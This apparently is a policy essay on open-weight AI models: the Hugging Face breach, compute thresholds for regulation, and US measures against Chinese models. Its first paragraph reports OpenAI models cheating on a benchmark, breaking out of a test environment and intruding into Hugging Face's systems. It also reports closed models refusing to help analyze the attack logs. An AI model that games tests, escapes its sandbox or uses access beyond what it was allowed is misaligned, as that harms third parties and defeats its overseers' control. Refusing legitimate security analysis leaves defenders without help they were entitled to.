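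In July, while trying to cheat on a benchmark, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Hugging Face then tried to analyze the records of the attack with commercial closed models, which refused on security grounds, so the company used open models on its own machines.

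Supporters also make a broader economic argument. In a letter dated July 24, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), 25 companies and organizations wrote that open models let universities and small firms build on advanced AI without training it themselves, and that competition among many suppliers lowers prices. Some communities care more about ownership than price. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models under a license that keeps the recordings with the people who gave them. Te reo Māori has almost no commercial market, so large companies have little reason to serve it.

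The main objection to open models is that nobody can recall one after it is published. The developer of a closed model can correct a fault, refuse dangerous requests or cut off a customer. Anthropic says that in October 2026 it banned tens of thousands of accounts for trying to copy its models' reasoning. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable. The companies behind the July letter concede that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse." But they argue that defenders need models as strong as the attackers', and that closed systems can also fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

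The Hugging Face breach is weak general evidence for either side of the debate over open models. The attacking models were closed and under their developer's control, so control of the weights was not enough to prevent the attack. But the breach also shows what strong models can do, and the UK's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models reach a given level of hacking skill four to seven months after closed ones.

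Pilz and colleagues consider it most important how long a dangerous ability takes to spread from the first model that has it to people who would misuse it. During that time, the leading laboratory can use its own model to find and repair software flaws. Publishing the leading model's weights would reduce that time to zero, but publishing a model no better than those already available for download changes much less, since an attacker could use one of the others. The case for caution is therefore strongest for the first model with a new dangerous ability and weakens each month after that.

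A few months may be enough to repair software, but biological threats could be harder to counter. Pilz and colleagues warn that even an excellent model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model designed. They suggest controls on laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA orders, which work whether an attacker uses an open or a closed model. They also propose giving vetted researchers access to parameters without publishing them. That would preserve some outside scrutiny, but it would not help a broadcaster or company that wants to run a model for years without asking permission.

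### Rules that count FLOPs

Several laws use training compute to define which models need special oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs poses a "systemic risk" and requires its developer to test it for dangers and report serious incidents. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, unless their model exceeds this threshold. The frontier AI laws of California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOPs.

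Regulating models by the number of FLOPs used to train them is practical because developers know the approximate count before training begins and almost all small developers are exempt. It also fits the argument that the developers who spend the most encounter new dangers first. Pilz and colleagues recommend oversight of large computing clusters for that reason, but add that it addresses the worst risks only temporarily.

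A compute threshold weakens over time because better methods keep raising the capability that a fixed number of FLOPs can produce. GPT-4, in March 2023, was the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOPs. If the compute needed for a given result falls 2.8-fold a year, matching GPT-4 in December 2026 would take about 2 × 10²³ FLOPs, or $400,000 of rented chips. If it falls sixfold a year, the run would take 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs and cost $23,000. Both estimates have wide margins of error, but either run would be far below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs.

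Recent models give the same impression without extrapolation. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold, and most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall below the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold of another rule, though the largest may well exceed it. Distillation adds another gap, because a student model's compute count excludes the compute used to train its teacher.

Regulators may also be unable to check how much compute a model was trained with. When a later account doubled the number of active parameters attributed to Kimi K3, the estimate of its training compute rose from just below the European threshold to well above it. Moonshot has not published the token count that would show whether the model crossed the threshold.

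Lowering the threshold each year would bring in developers it isn't meant to cover. To keep covering models that match GPT-4, the European threshold would now have to be between 1.2 × 10²² and 2 × 10²³ FLOPs. The lower figure would cover a training run the size of the largest Cerebras-GPT model's, which 64 rented chips can finish in ten days, and even the higher one would cover Apertus. The threshold would still miss some dangerous tools. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOPs to train, and that related tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

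Governments can instead test what a model does. The White House took this approach in August 2026 with a plan for developers to voluntarily submit models for testing before release if benchmarks show the most advanced hacking ability. Developers and officials may disagree about what "most advanced" means, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), an account of American press reports by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Capability tests also come after the developer has spent the money and has strong reasons to release the model. Compute still makes sense as an easy first filter for choosing which models to test, provided officials can also examine a smaller model that performs unusually well.

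### Washington's dispute over Chinese models

The same White House plan exempts open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported this on August 5 in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, after a meeting with technology companies. Xinhua added that officials might still review an exempt model later if its abilities increased sharply. For several weeks before the decision, the administration had considered much tougher measures against open models from China.

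It had considered similar measures in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four proposals:

- putting several Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would cut them off from American companies that lack a license
- an official security warning about their models
- an order making American hosts liable for security breaches
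- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models

Officials who feared slowing innovation stopped all four. By mid-2026 some of those officials had left the government. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign companies in April of exploiting American models. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable.

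The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, relaying the New York Times, reports that senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organized against the restrictions. OpenAI later joined Google in signing the July letter supporting open weights, but Anthropic did not sign. A company can favor open models in general and still want Chinese ones restricted.

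Money explains much of this line-up. Axios observed that companies selling chips and other infrastructure gain from every additional model, while closed laboratories lose customers to free ones, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Mozilla, whose data appear throughout this debate, also signed the letter. A company can benefit from a warning that is true, so these interests don't settle whether the security worries are justified.

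After the protests, the administration dropped the restrictions for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. As of mid-October, it had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou. Tom's Hardware pointed out that a complete ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because people can download and copy the files. Khawam likewise argues that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. A government can forbid a cloud company to host a model or an agency to buy it, but it can do little about a copy on a private server.

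Congress has focused on what the government buys. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on October 1, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models and from buying software built on them. A provision in the Senate's defense bill would forbid the Department of Defense to use models from ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The provision also covers models "substantially derived" from those models through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or rounding parameters to fewer bits. Zhou described both as proposals that had not yet become law.

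The word "substantially" could matter to American developers. A defense contractor would need to know, for example, whether the early training data from Kimi K2.5 disqualifies Thinking Machines' Inkling. Companies may avoid Chinese models as a precaution, even where the law allows them.

The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. If that power covered open models, officials would have to use it before release, because blocking a model later would not stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

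*Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, December 2, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to keep open-weight models available, citing lower costs across many industries. If lawmakers banned Chinese models now, the group's members would have better American substitutes than in July, because Amazon has since released Ergo.
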